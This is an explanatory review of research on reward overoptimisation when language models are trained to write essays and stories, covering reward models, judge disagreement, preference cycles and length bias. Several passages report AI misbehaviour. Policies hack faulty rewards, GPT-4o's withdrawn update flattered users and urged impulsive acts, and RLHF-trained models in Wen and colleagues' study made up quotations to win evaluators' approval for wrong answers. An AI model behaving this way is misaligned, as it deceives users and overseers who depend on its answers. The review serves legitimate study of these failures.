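The paper's main result is that a KL penalty gives no protection here. Suppose the reference model writes a draft scoring above t with probability 1/t³. A new policy could write drafts scoring above 1,000 in 1% of cases and otherwise behave as before, which would raise the average reward by at least 10 at a KL divergence of about 0.15. Another policy could write drafts scoring above a million in 0.001% of cases and raise the average just as much, at a KL divergence of about 0.0003. If scores were normally distributed with variance 1, even the first policy would have a KL divergence of about 5,000.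 Under a heavy tail, some policy can always get an enormous reward while staying almost identical to the reference model, and its essays are on average no better.

This can't strictly happen when output length is limited, because a finite set of texts has a highest score. Kwa and colleagues treat a reward as heavy-tailed for practical purposes if it follows a heavy-tailed distribution up to very large values. In their example, an ordinary reward model stood in for true quality, and they added an artificial heavy-tailed bonus for the word "the". They trained a policy on the sum, with a KL penalty. At first it wrote reasonable text that used "the" slightly too often. Later it filled its outputs with the word, and its score passed one billion.

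Actual reward models don't seem to have such heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues examined the scores that two open reward models gave to tens of thousands of texts, and most of the distributions looked roughly normal. They also searched directly for token sequences with extreme scores. Using the best one 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of about 13. Results from two fairly small models may not hold for every reward model, but heavy tails are not the obvious explanation for what Gao and colleagues saw.

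### Errors that favour bad drafts

Kwa and colleagues prove that true quality keeps rising as the penalty weakens if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit. Since quality fell in the earlier experiments, they suspect that the errors are not independent of quality. A reader of the blog post had objected to the independence assumption on similar grounds. People choose a measure because it works in ordinary cases, but hard optimisation leads to unusual ones, where the measure may have nothing to do with quality. Such errors aren't spread evenly over good and bad drafts.

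A small amount of dependence is enough to reverse the result from the table. Suppose a policy writes good drafts, whose scores average 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and bad drafts, whose scores average 0. If the scores of the bad drafts are spread more widely, some bad draft will eventually have the highest score, although every error is normal. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) estimates when this happens:

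n = exp((difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²))

The formula gives about 3,000 drafts if the bad drafts have a standard deviation of 1.25, and about 23 if it is 1.4. The paper derives the formula as an approximation for right and wrong answers to problems with a checkable solution, but the same reasoning applies to any two groups of drafts that a judge scores with different consistency.

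In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove the general rule for best-of-n. Drawing more drafts can lower the winner's true quality only if, within some range of scores, the policy's higher-scoring drafts are worse on average than its lower-scoring ones. When the scoring errors are normally distributed but largest on the worst drafts, a large enough n produces winners that are worse than a draft picked at random.

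The rule also explains why a reward model's overall accuracy is a poor guide. With 64 drafts, about half of the winners come from the top 1% of the ranking, so a fault confined to that 1% can decide the outcome while hardly changing average accuracy. In one of the simulations where quality fell, the judge's ranking accuracy was still 0.83.

Gui and colleagues rarely found this fall on real data. Across 65 combinations of task and learned reward model, with 32 answers per prompt, the only failures were in writing code. They produced a clearer fall by showing a reward model answers to mathematics problems without the problems. The share of top-scoring answers that were correct peaked with 4 answers per problem and was about six percentage points lower with 256. When the same reward model also saw the problems, there was no statistically reliable drop.

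These tasks have right answers, and best-of-n only chooses among drafts that the policy already writes. Training can move the policy beyond those drafts. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how models exploit faulty rewards, describes how strong optimisation moves a policy towards outputs that were scarce in the reward model's training data. For such outputs, superficial features that used to accompany quality can dominate the score. Gao and colleagues give length as an example. If the longer answer was usually better in the comparisons, a reward model may learn that longer is always better, and the policy will keep lengthening its answers past the point where readers benefit. Gao and colleagues think such failures are the main reason their gold scores fell.

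Optimising a score with large random errors still improves the essays. Optimisation does harm when the judge's errors are heavy-tailed, or when they favour bad drafts that the policy can learn to produce. The argument for unending optimisation therefore can't rest only on the premise that the score differs from quality.

### Stories written for a judge

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) provides the most detailed recent evidence on writing. It follows the same plan as Gao and colleagues, but uses short stories and LLM judges that compare two texts. The researchers started with pairs of stories from Reddit and counted the one with more votes as better. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 21,000 of these pairs to serve as the gold judge, and it agreed with the votes on 79% of pairs outside its training data. The gold judge then labelled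 further pairs of human-written stories, and the researchers trained smaller judges on those labels.

Some of the smaller judges were "answer-only" and learned by imitation to name the better story straight away. The others were "thinking" judges, which wrote out their reasoning first and learned by reinforcement learning to reach the right verdict. Each judge was then used to train a policy. The policy wrote two stories for a prompt, the judge compared them in both orders, and if the verdicts didn't cancel out, a step of direct preference optimisation made the preferred story more likely. Every ten steps, the researchers calculated two sets of Elo ratings for the policy, one from the gold judge's verdicts and one from the training judge's. On the Elo scale, a lead of 400 points means ten-to-one odds of winning a comparison.

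In one run, both the policy and its thinking judge had 4 billion parameters. The policy's gold rating fell from 803 at step 320 to 501 at step 460, where the run ended. Over the same steps, its rating from the judge used to train it rose from 1,808 to 1,972. These ratings imply that the gold judge would prefer a story from step 320 to one from step 460 about 85% of the time, while the training judge would prefer the later story about 72% of the time.

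Some of that fall may be noise. The gold rating was 577 only ten steps before the end. The peak is also the highest of 47 noisy ratings, so it probably overstates how good the policy was at that step, just as the winner of 100 drafts has an inflated score. But a fall of 300 points is several times larger than the drop over the last ten steps.

Not every run fell as far. Across eight matched pairs of runs, policies with thinking judges lost an average of 130 points between their peak and final ratings, and those with answer-only judges lost 60. Several runs were at or near their best when the researchers stopped them. Larger policies peaked sooner under the 4-billion-parameter thinking judge. The 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at around step 130, and the two smallest peaked near the end. Gao and colleagues found that policy size barely affected where the peak came, but they measured its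 position by KL divergence, not training steps, so the two results don't directly conflict.

A judge's accuracy on a fixed test also did not predict how useful it was for training. At every size, the thinking judges agreed with the gold labels more often than the answer-only judges, but in seven of the eight comparisons the answer-only judge produced the policy with the higher peak. Similarly, a version of one thinking judge with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later version of the same judge with 82.3%. The test used stories by people, whereas during training the judge compares stories from a policy that is changing in response to its verdicts.

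Raychev and colleagues also varied the KL weight λ, from 0.1 down to 0.002, using an answer-only judge. The weakest penalty produced the highest peak gold rating, 1,122, while the strongest never reached 400. The trend was not perfectly regular, since 0.02 did slightly better than 0.01. In these runs, a strong penalty kept the policy from making improvements that would have raised its gold rating. Engineers who choose a large λ to be safe may therefore stop well short of peak quality.

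A high gold rating did not guarantee varied writing. In the run with a 4-billion-parameter policy and an answer-only judge of the same size, 94% of the stories from the point where the gold rating peaked began with the same opening line. Someone reading a collection of these stories would probably not consider this the best point in the run, but a judge that sees only two stories at a time cannot detect that hundreds of others start the same way.

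*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, a second paper from October 2026, reports the same divergence without relying on this gold judge. When policies were trained only on a reward model, their scores kept rising in both creative writing and clinical counselling, while their results on external benchmarks declined. In the fiction experiment by Motwani and colleagues, by contrast, the win rate stayed roughly level, so further training brought little benefit but no clear harm.

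The story ratings depend heavily on the gold judge. It was trained on Reddit votes on human stories, and its 79% agreement with those votes doesn't show that it can judge the unusual text a policy writes late in training. The smaller judges were trained on its labels and belong to the same model family. Raychev and colleagues raise the possibility that the answer-only judges did better partly because the gold judge is also an answer-only model. They had a different, much larger model compare the best stories from the two kinds of run. It chose the stories from runs with answer-only judges in 42 of 80 comparisons, which is close to an even split, so the ranking of the two kinds of judge remains unconfirmed. That check used only stories from each run's peak, so it doesn't test the fall from 803 to 501. No human readers compared the stories from step 320 with those from step 460.

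## Why an essay may have no single best version

Researchers who measure overoptimisation treat the true quality of a story as a number. A gold judge supplies this number, and a smaller judge estimates it with errors. Essays may not have such a number. People who call essay quality subjective may mean that graders are inconsistent, that readers want different things, or that nobody can rank two good essays. Each of these causes a different problem for a policy that should find the best draft and stop.

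### The same grader on a different day

Suppose one essay on banning cars deserves a mark of 7.2 and another deserves 7.0. A grader's marks vary around these with a standard deviation of 0.5, depending on the grader's mood, tiredness and what they read just before. The worse essay then gets the higher mark about 39% of the time. Averaging 25 independent readings of each essay reduces this to about 8%. If the gap is 0.1 instead of 0.2, reaching the same error rate takes 100 readings of each, because halving the gap quadruples the number needed.

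A best essay still exists under this kind of noise, but finding it takes more work as the drafts get closer in quality. Training updates continue in the meantime, and if four drafts are equally good, the policy learns to write one of them by chance.

Language models are inconsistent graders too. For *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of Large Language Models for Automated Assessment* (2025), researchers had several models grade the same student work three times. In most cases, a model's three sets of marks showed no statistically significant agreement with one another. (A small sample can also produce this result, so it doesn't establish how large the inconsistency is.)

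An ordinary reward model hides the noise in labellers' choices but doesn't remove it, because the model may learn from a choice that a labeller made on a bad day and score every later essay accordingly.

### Readers who want different essays

More readings don't help when readers disagree for good. Suppose Ana wants a tight argument about the car ban, Ben wants a personal story about living in the city, and they rate three drafts out of ten:

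| | Ana | Ben | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tight argument | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| Personal story | 2 | 10 | 6 |
| Half and half | 7 | 7 | 7 |

The half-and-half draft has the highest average, although it is neither reader's favourite. If both readers gave it only a 5, the other two drafts would tie for the best average, and choosing either would leave one reader with an essay they rated 2.

Pairwise comparisons lose even this information. Ana and Ben disagree about every pair of drafts, so a Bradley-Terry model fitted to their choices gives all three the same score. Because the scores are equal, disagreement in this case stops the policy's updates instead of prolonging them, even though each reader has a favourite.

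An exact tie like this is easily broken. If 60% of readers share Ana's taste, the argument's reward exceeds the story's by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If the reference model writes only these two drafts, equally often, the formula for the penalised optimum gives a trained policy that writes the argument 60% of the time at λ = 1, 98% of the time at λ = 0.1, and always if there is no penalty. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) uses the term preference collapse for a policy that favours the leading output more heavily than people's preferences warrant. Collapse can happen even if the reward model has captured those preferences accurately. Training has an optimum here, but when the penalty is small or absent, 40% of readers nearly always get the essay they like less.

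### Majorities that go in circles

With three readers, a best essay may not exist even as a compromise. Suppose they rank essays A, B and C as follows:

- Reader 1: A, then B, then C
- Reader 2: B, then C, then A
- Reader 3: C, then A, then B

Suppose three readers compare versions A, B and C of an essay. Readers 1 and 3 prefer A to B, readers 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and readers 2 and 3 prefer C to A. An editor who followed the majority could replace B with A, A with C, and C with B, returning to the original version after three revisions that each won by two votes to one. Each reader's ranking is consistent, but the majority's preferences form a cycle. Social choice theorists call this a Condorcet cycle, after the eighteenth-century mathematician who described it.

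No set of scores fits these majorities, because A would have to score above B, B above C, and C above A. A Bradley-Terry model trained on equal numbers of each comparison gives all three essays the same score, so it predicts an even split for every pair, but the readers split two to one. If labellers compared C with A less often than the other pairs, A would get the highest score. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) make the general point in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that a reward model's scores depend on which outputs people compared.

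One reader's preferences can also form a cycle if the reader judges different pairs by different criteria. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) describes a dataset of such cycles. For example, response A beats B on honesty, B beats C on helpfulness, and C beats A on honesty. The researchers searched for these triplets, so the dataset shows how cycles can arise but not how common they are.

### A mixture instead of a best essay

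Munos and colleagues replace the single score with a preference model, which takes two outputs and estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. Training becomes a game in which two policies answer the same prompt, and each policy's payoff is the probability that its output wins. They look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies where neither can get a higher payoff if only that policy changes. In this game, an equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against every other policy.

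In the example with three readers, a policy that always writes A loses to C two times out of three, and B and C have the same weakness. A policy that writes each essay a third of the time does better. Against A, it ties when it writes A, wins a third of the votes with B, and wins two thirds with C:

(1/2 + 1/3 + 2/3) / 3 = 1/2

The result is the same against B and C, so no rival can beat the mixture. The optimum of this game is a probability distribution over essays. A user who asks for one essay gets a single draw from that distribution, and a majority of readers would still prefer one of the other two essays.

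Munos and colleagues give an example with three types of reader and three possible outputs. Each type strictly prefers one output in one pair and is indifferent about the other pairs. We can set the types' shares of the population at 30%, 35% and 35%. A policy trained on a reward model then always writes the first output, although a randomly chosen reader would prefer the second to the first 65% of the time. The equilibrium policy writes the three outputs 35%, 35% and 30% of the time. If the first type of reader became slightly more common than the others, the reward-trained policy would switch to always writing the second output, while the equilibrium policy would change only a little.

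They also prove that adding a KL penalty leaves exactly one equilibrium. However, two policies that keep adapting to each other can circle around it without reaching it. Their algorithm, Nash-MD, makes the current policy compete against a blend of itself and the reference model. After T steps, the policy's KL divergence from the equilibrium is at most a constant divided by T + 1. The proof covers policies stored as a table of probabilities, which are simpler than neural networks. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) analyses a more realistic kind of policy and proves that simple self-play converges with high probability. It also finds a possible source of instability and proposes a modified algorithm to control it.

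In tests on summarising text, judged by a much larger language model, the best version of Nash-MD beat a policy trained on a reward model about 60% of the time, while plain self-play beat the same policy 49% of the time. Munos and colleagues warn that the comparison isn't quite fair, because the methods learn from different models of preference.

### How common the circles are

If three readers ranked three essays at random, there would be about a 6% chance of a cycle (12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings). *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that with at least three readers, the probability of a cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. It also proves that a reward model can represent the majority's preferences only if there are no cycles.

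If some mediocre essays form a cycle, no score can match all the readers' preferences, but one essay might still beat all the others. Liu and colleagues therefore also estimate how likely such a winner is. With three readers, the probability falls roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of responses, so having a hundred times as many responses makes a winner about ten times less likely. When no response beats all the others, the equilibrium policy must mix several responses (at least three if there are no tied votes).

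These theorems assume that readers' rankings come from random draws whose weights stay within fixed limits. Real readers share standards, and nearly all would rank a coherent essay above an incoherent one, so the theorems may greatly overstate how often the best drafts form a cycle.

Language-model judges have low rates of circular preferences in some settings. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports a rate of 0.020 for one set of GPT-4o judgements and a higher rate for a weaker judge. But *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that GPT-4-Turbo's preferences generally became more circular as the models it was comparing got closer in quality. Drafts from a single policy late in training are likely to be close in quality, so low average rates may not apply to them. Neither paper measured how often human readers of essays have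 circular preferences.

### Essays read one after another

A reader who compares two essays in isolation may like a device that would be tiresome in the tenth essay of the day. Suppose opening with a one-sentence paragraph is worth 1 − 2p points to a reader, where p is the share of recent essays that open this way. This opening is worth nearly one point when it is rare, nothing when half of recent essays use it, and minus one point when they all do.

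The average benefit per essay is p(1 − 2p), which is highest when a quarter of essays use the device. Training on comparisons pushes its use past this point, because at any p below one half, an essay with the device still beats the same essay without it. If labellers keep supplying fresh comparisons, the push ends at p = 1/2, where the device no longer helps. If the reward model learned only from comparisons made when the device was rare, its use spreads until every essay has it and each is one point worse than it would be without it. The numbers are invented, but a policy like the one whose stories nearly all began with the same line would cause this problem for anyone who read several of its stories.

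Readers' tastes also depend on what they believe about the author. The journalist Max Read, in *What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?*, argues that people in blind comparisons often choose the text they think a human wrote. He cites a 2024 study by Porter and Machery, whose participants identified the authors of poems correctly 46.6% of the time, worse than guessing. They could apparently tell the two styles apart but mistook the simpler AI poems for human ones. When texts are labelled, people prefer the one labelled as human-written, even when an AI wrote it.

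If Read is right, readers who learn to associate smooth prose with machines may start to prefer clumsier writing. A reward model trained before that change would still reward smoothness. Read is interpreting other people's results, and no experiment has confirmed that preferences reverse in this way. But his argument suggests that the best draft this year may not be the best next year, even for the same readers.

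### Two good essays that nobody can rank

The philosopher Ruth Chang has argued that two things can be comparable even when neither is better and they are not equal. She calls such things "on a par". For example, a careful reader might compare an essay on the car ban that has an unusually clear argument with another that has vivid descriptions of the streets, and think neither is better. If the essays were exactly equal, correcting a clumsy sentence in the first would make it better than the second. But the reader may well feel that the correction improves the first essay without making it better than the second, in which case the two were not equal.

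Not everyone accepts that two essays can be on a par. John Broome has argued that vagueness in the word "better" explains such cases more convincingly, and a sceptic could say that the reader hasn't noticed which essay is better. Noise in the reader's judgements would also make the choice difficult, but more readings would then eventually reveal an order, which they can't do if the essays are on a par.

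A single score can't represent parity. It must place the second essay above, below or level with the first, and if they are level, any improvement to the first puts it ahead. Suppose readers split evenly between the second essay and the first, whether the first is in its original or corrected version, but 90% prefer the corrected version to the original. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to equal numbers of these comparisons predicts that 64% would prefer the corrected essay to the second one. Training on that model's scores will favour the corrected essay over the second, although readers were evenly split between them.

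A person who can't find a better essay than these two can reasonably hand in either. Parity may therefore make it easier for a human writer to stop, even though training a policy on a score would still favour one of them.

### When a sum looks like an essay

Rankings can also hide the difference between questions with right answers and questions of taste. In *Reward Collapse in Aligning Large Language Models*, Song, Cai and colleagues (2023) found that reward models trained on rankings can end up giving the responses to every prompt the same spread of scores, whether the prompt asks for a fact or a story.

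The reason is visible with three outputs and scores limited to the range from 0 to 1. For each pair, training tries to increase a function U of the gap between the higher-ranked output's score and the lower-ranked one's. The best output gets 1 and the worst gets 0. The middle score m then has to maximise

U(1 − m) + U(m)

For a function with diminishing returns, such as the one in the Bradley-Terry model, the best-fitting middle score is m = 0.5, whatever the prompt. Suppose labellers rank three answers to 17 × 24 in the order "408", "The answer is 408" and "398". A reward model that fits this ranking as well as possible scores them 1, 0.5 and 0, the same scores it would give three ranked short stories. The two correct answers should get the same high score, but the policy learns to prefer "408".

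This collapse happens late in training, once the reward model is flexible enough to fit each prompt's ranking separately. Song and colleagues propose changing the training function according to the prompt, so that scores for factual questions gather at the two ends of the range while scores for open-ended ones spread out. This method still requires someone to decide how open-ended each prompt is.

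Engineers still use rankings for open-ended writing because judges find them easier to calibrate than absolute marks. *RankBuffer* (2026) keeps an ordered list of earlier responses to each prompt, places new drafts among them, and converts their ranks into rewards with a fixed maximum. As the policy changes, the method extends the list beyond its old limits, so the quality needed to earn the maximum reward can keep rising.

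### How far readers agree

Human graders agree fairly well on some qualities of an essay and poorly on others. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026), three readers marked 30 Korean essays by students and language models. The study measured agreement with intraclass correlations, which give the share of variation in marks that comes from real differences between essays. For organisation, the correlation was 0.62 for a single reader and 0.83 for the average of three. For content, it was 0.62 even after averaging, which implies about 0.36 for one reader. The readers agreed little on natural phrasing or on the creativity of content and expression.

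Other measures can make agreement look higher. *Exposía* (2026), a study of student research proposals and peer feedback, uses raw quadratic weighted agreement, which penalises disagreements by the square of their size. In the usual version of this measure, two graders who differ by one mark on every essay still get 0.94 out of 1 on a five-point scale. Most studies of automated grading use a related measure that corrects for chance, according to *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025). That review uses human marks as its reference point, though it acknowledges that human graders disagree with each other.

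The best-known recent figures for fiction mostly measure how well models predict people's choices, and are little help in judging how well people agree. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) assembled the Reddit story pairs that Raychev and colleagues later used. Its best trained reward models picked the story with more votes 78% of the time, and the best model without special training did so 73% of the time. Pairs whose vote counts differed by less than 25% had already been removed, so the remaining pairs were the easier cases.

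They also generated 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and asked 46 people to compare the stories that their reward model ranked best and worst. People chose the top-ranked story 57% of the time and the bottom-ranked one 41%. These overall percentages could mean that readers disagreed about most pairs, or that they agreed with each other and the reward model was often wrong.

*Beyond Correctness* (2025) removed responses with serious grammatical or factual errors, had trained annotators score the rest from 0 to 3, and built 1,800 pairs of creative texts. Standard reward models picked the preferred text 52.7% of the time and general-purpose language models 53.9%, both close to chance. One of the three reward models that reason before judging reached 81.8% on the English pairs and 73.3% on the Chinese pairs, but the other two scored between 50% and 63%.

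This result doesn't show that people's taste in writing is random. Each pair needed two of three annotators to agree on which text was better, but two of three will always agree on a two-way choice unless someone scores the texts equally. The required one-point gap was a stricter filter, and it removed the close cases that would show how much readers differ. The texts were reportedly matched for length, yet the preferred English texts averaged 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840, so length may still have influenced the choices.

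A teacher might object that examiners mark essays every year without much trouble. They generally recognise a bad essay, and the exam has a top mark. Their judgements could be consistent for weak essays and vary only among the strongest, in which case a policy could at least learn when an essay is good enough.

Some of the evidence fits this view. In the Korean study, every reader gave the essays by three of the four language models 5 out of 5 for keeping to the topic. Like a correct sum, those essays could not be improved on that criterion. But the same readers had trouble agreeing about creativity, which may matter most once an essay is competent. However, Fein and colleagues cite research from 1982 in which expert writers agreed closely when ranking poetry and prose, so agreement isn't limited to basic faults.

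None of these studies reports agreement separately for weak and strong essays, which would be needed to support the teacher's claim. Even if one did, lower agreement near the top would be hard to interpret, because agreement also falls when essays are more alike. The correlation for organisation was 0.62. If readers made errors of the same size on a set of good essays that differed from one another only half as much, it would fall to about 0.29. Drafts from a trained policy would lower it in the same way if they resembled one another.

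## What human evaluators' judgements teach a model, and what they leave out

Two readers can agree completely that one essay is better than another and still disagree about whether the better one is ready to hand in. Comparisons record only the point on which they agree. Because the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores, a constant c added to both cancels out:

(r_A + c) − (r_B + c) = r_A − r_B

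Suppose an engineer counts a draft as good enough if it scores above zero. Of the four drafts on cars that scored 1.2, 0.4, 0.9 and −0.1, three would pass. If we add 1 to each score, all four pass, and if we subtract 2 instead, all four fail. The three sets of scores fit the labellers' comparisons equally well, so the engineer can't use more comparisons to find out which set correctly separates the drafts that are good enough from those that aren't.

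The constant can also differ from prompt to prompt, as *From Approximation to Emergence* points out. A score of 3 might belong to a fine essay on cars and a poor one on housing, so a rule such as "stop revising at 3" would apply a different standard to each. The work therefore advises engineers to test a reward model on comparisons it has not seen. Statisticians who need definite numbers fix the constant by convention. For example, *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) makes the scores of all the items add up to zero, so the average essay scores zero however good or bad the set is.

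An engineer could avoid the problem by comparing every draft with an essay already known to be acceptable. But someone must first judge that essay acceptable on its own, which is a different kind of judgement from comparing two essays.

### Judgements that could show where "good enough" lies

The most direct question is whether a reader accepts a draft or rejects it. A reward model trained on the answers could use the formula

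P(accept) = 1 / (1 + exp(−r))

in which a score of 0 means that half of readers would accept the draft. Adding 2 to that score raises the prediction from 50% to 88%, and readers' actual decisions could show that this is wrong. The probability also has a ceiling. A draft with a score of 5 already has a 99.3% chance of acceptance, so if this probability is the reward, no later draft can gain even one percentage point. (GRPO's division by the standard deviation would still turn that tiny gain into a full-sized update.) The drawback is that a reader who accepts two drafts gives no information about which is better.

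Graders also use the same scale differently. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) collected aesthetic judgements both as scores from 1 to 5 and as comparisons. Annotators' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, so a 3 was praise from one annotator and criticism from another. Some gave a 1 or a 5 in only 10% of cases, others in 81%. The comparisons were more consistent. Individual annotators' rankings correlated with the group's at 0.78 to 0.92 with comparisons and 0.71 to 0.87 with scores. This is a good reason to prefer comparisons for ranking drafts, but some of the disagreement between graders may be about how good is good enough, which comparisons don't record.

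Collecting many ratings of each text helps show how much readers disagree about it. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) took 50 open-ended prompts with 15 responses each and collected 25 ratings of every response, 18,750 in all. With that many ratings, researchers can distinguish a response that everyone finds adequate from one that half the readers love and half reject, even if both average 3 out of 5.

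A labeller could also be allowed to call a tie. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) mentions an extension of the Bradley-Terry model by Rao and Kupper from 1967, which adds a threshold h that the difference in scores has to overcome:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B − h)))

Swapping A and B in the formula gives the probability that B wins, and the remainder is the probability of a tie. If h is 0.5, readers call a tie about 24% of the time when the scores are equal and about 5% of the time when they differ by 3.

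Ties would give a writer one reason to stop, because they show that readers no longer notice the revisions. But two terrible essays can also tie, so a tie doesn't show that the essay is good, and adding the same constant to both scores still leaves the formula's result unchanged. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, annotators' tie rates ranged from 0 to 25.7%. Those who called more ties agreed less with the group, so some of their ties probably hid real differences.

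When labellers have to pick a winner, their slight preferences are unstable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons of chatbot answers after three days and preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. They did so 73.9% of the time when they had originally found one answer "much" better, and 58.6% of the time when they had found it only "slightly" better. The researchers therefore left the slight preferences out of their tests. A policy late in training mostly produces drafts that differ slightly, so its updates would depend on preferences that people often reverse.

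Edits contain more information than any of these judgements. An edit marks a place where the editor saw a fault, and a passage or whole essay left unmarked has met that editor's standard. Engineers can easily lose this second kind of information when they turn edits into training pairs with the edited version as the winner, because an essay that needed no editing produces no pair.

One could also ask what a reader would pay for another revision. Suppose a client would pay £50 for a first revision of the essay on cars, £20 for a second and £2 for a third, and each revision costs £10 of an editor's time. The client should stop after two. Deciding when to stop requires comparing the benefit of another revision with its cost, and asking this question makes that possible, but the answer depends on the client's budget and on what the essay is for.

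Most preference data still consists of comparisons. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues reported that the labellers who produced their training data agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and a separate group 77% of the time. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) reports 71.4% agreement among experts comparing research reports, with less agreement on the arts than on law or science. Even if evaluators agreed completely, their comparisons would not show whether a single report was good enough to use.

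### Length

Training on people's judgements can exaggerate superficial features of answers, and length is the best-known example. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2023 study in which a policy rewarded according to votes on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange learned to write long answers of lower quality. LLM judges also prefer longer answers. Wolfe's *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* lists this among their standard biases, along with a preference for their own writing.

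The labellers don't need to be biased for this to happen. Suppose the quality of an essay rises with length up to 800 words and then falls, as the readers' patience runs out. The labellers compare only essays of between 200 and 600 words, and they always choose correctly. Within that range the longer essay is always better, so a reward model could fit their choices with a straight line:

| Length in words | True quality | Learned reward |
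|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| 600 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| 800 | 4.00 | 4.75 |
| 1,200 | 3.00 | 6.75 |
| 1,600 | 0 | 8.75 |

The numbers are invented. No labeller made a mistake, but a policy that follows the learned reward will write past 800 words and keep going.

Engineers can fix the length of a response so that a model can't raise its score by writing more. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a technical report from Meta, models asked to write missing sections of scientific papers wrote up to two or three times as much as the human authors had, and the extra length tended to raise their scores. The researchers then told the models to stay within about 15% of the original word count. This worked, although the models began using much of their reasoning to count words.

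### Flattery and the withdrawn GPT-4o update

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Among other changes, the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Its early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial, but together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

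A thumbs-up signals acceptance, so this reward had the zero point that comparisons lack. But users click soon after reading an answer, when flattery is pleasant and they haven't yet acted on the advice. They can therefore approve of answers that are bad for them, and a zero point doesn't correct for that. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the withdrawal, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

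The clicks may not have been the main cause. The same update changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI published no experiment that separated the effects.

Before the model's release, a trial with a small share of users suggested that they liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, and several were more worried about its tone than about flattery. None of the company's pre-release tests measured flattery directly. OpenAI followed the users' reaction and released the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

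### Phrases that please on a quick reading

Bloggers who read many stories by DeepSeek's R1 and similar models in 2025 complained that the same devices kept appearing. The models gave abstract things physical properties, so that laughter pooled on a floor or grief came in colours. They reused a few images, such as shadows, echoes and whispers, and wrote many sentences of the form "not this but that". Each device can be striking once, but it becomes grating when it appears in every paragraph.

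These bloggers suggest that the habit comes from the people who rated the training examples. Raters with little literary training, reading quickly, would reward a phrase that sounds profound at first. A model too weak to plan a good story could still learn a formula for such phrases, and training it to score well would make it use the formula everywhere.

This explanation is conjecture. It assumes that human ratings shaped the models' fiction, and the bloggers had no access to the ratings. The same style could come from formal prose in the training data, or from automatic judges that score it highly. One could test the idea by asking people to compare the same stories once at a glance and once after a slow reading. If the bloggers are right, the preference for these phrases should weaken on the slow reading.

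Low-quality AI text, often called "slop", is hard to filter out automatically. *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025) had people mark passages they considered slop. Standard text metrics did not match the annotators' preferences on qualities such as coherence and fluency, and capable reasoning models also failed to identify slop reliably.

### When readers approve of wrong answers

A careful reader can notice padding, flattery or a tired metaphor, but Wen and colleagues studied errors that readers miss. They trained one 7-billion-parameter model to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for its choice, and another model of the same size to write programs. For the questions, they used two reward models. One had learned from votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two chatbots' answers, and the other from people's evaluations of similar arguments. To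 imitate how people check code by trying a few simple cases, they rewarded any program that passed its two simplest tests.

They then paid people to judge answers the models gave before and after training, without saying which were which. For the questions, 35 evaluators had the passage and three minutes. For the programs, ten students had ten minutes and could run the code. The researchers already knew the correct results.

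| | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, specialised reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

Training barely changed how often the answers were correct. With the specialised reward, the evaluators did worse than chance. They reported that the trained model made up quotations or picked them selectively to support a wrong answer. The programs became harder to read and contained fewer of the errors that people usually look for.

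Wen and colleagues presented this as a natural result of standard RLHF, but researchers who later examined their code disputed that. During training, the policy received only the first few hundred tokens of passages about 5,000 tokens long, which was usually too little to answer the question. The reward models received none of the passage. The policy had no good way to answer correctly more often, so it could raise its score only by arguing more persuasively. When the critics repeated the Chatbot Arena experiment with a newer model and gave both the policy and the reward model the full passage, accuracy rose along with the reward.

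That replication covered only one of the three experiments and used no human evaluators. When the critics removed most of the passage again in their new set-up, accuracy fell a long way. But the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy didn't return, so the change of model or prompt must also have mattered. The paper's first author replied that many developers cut off long texts during training, and that hiding the passage from the reward model imitates people who have no time to check a long source.

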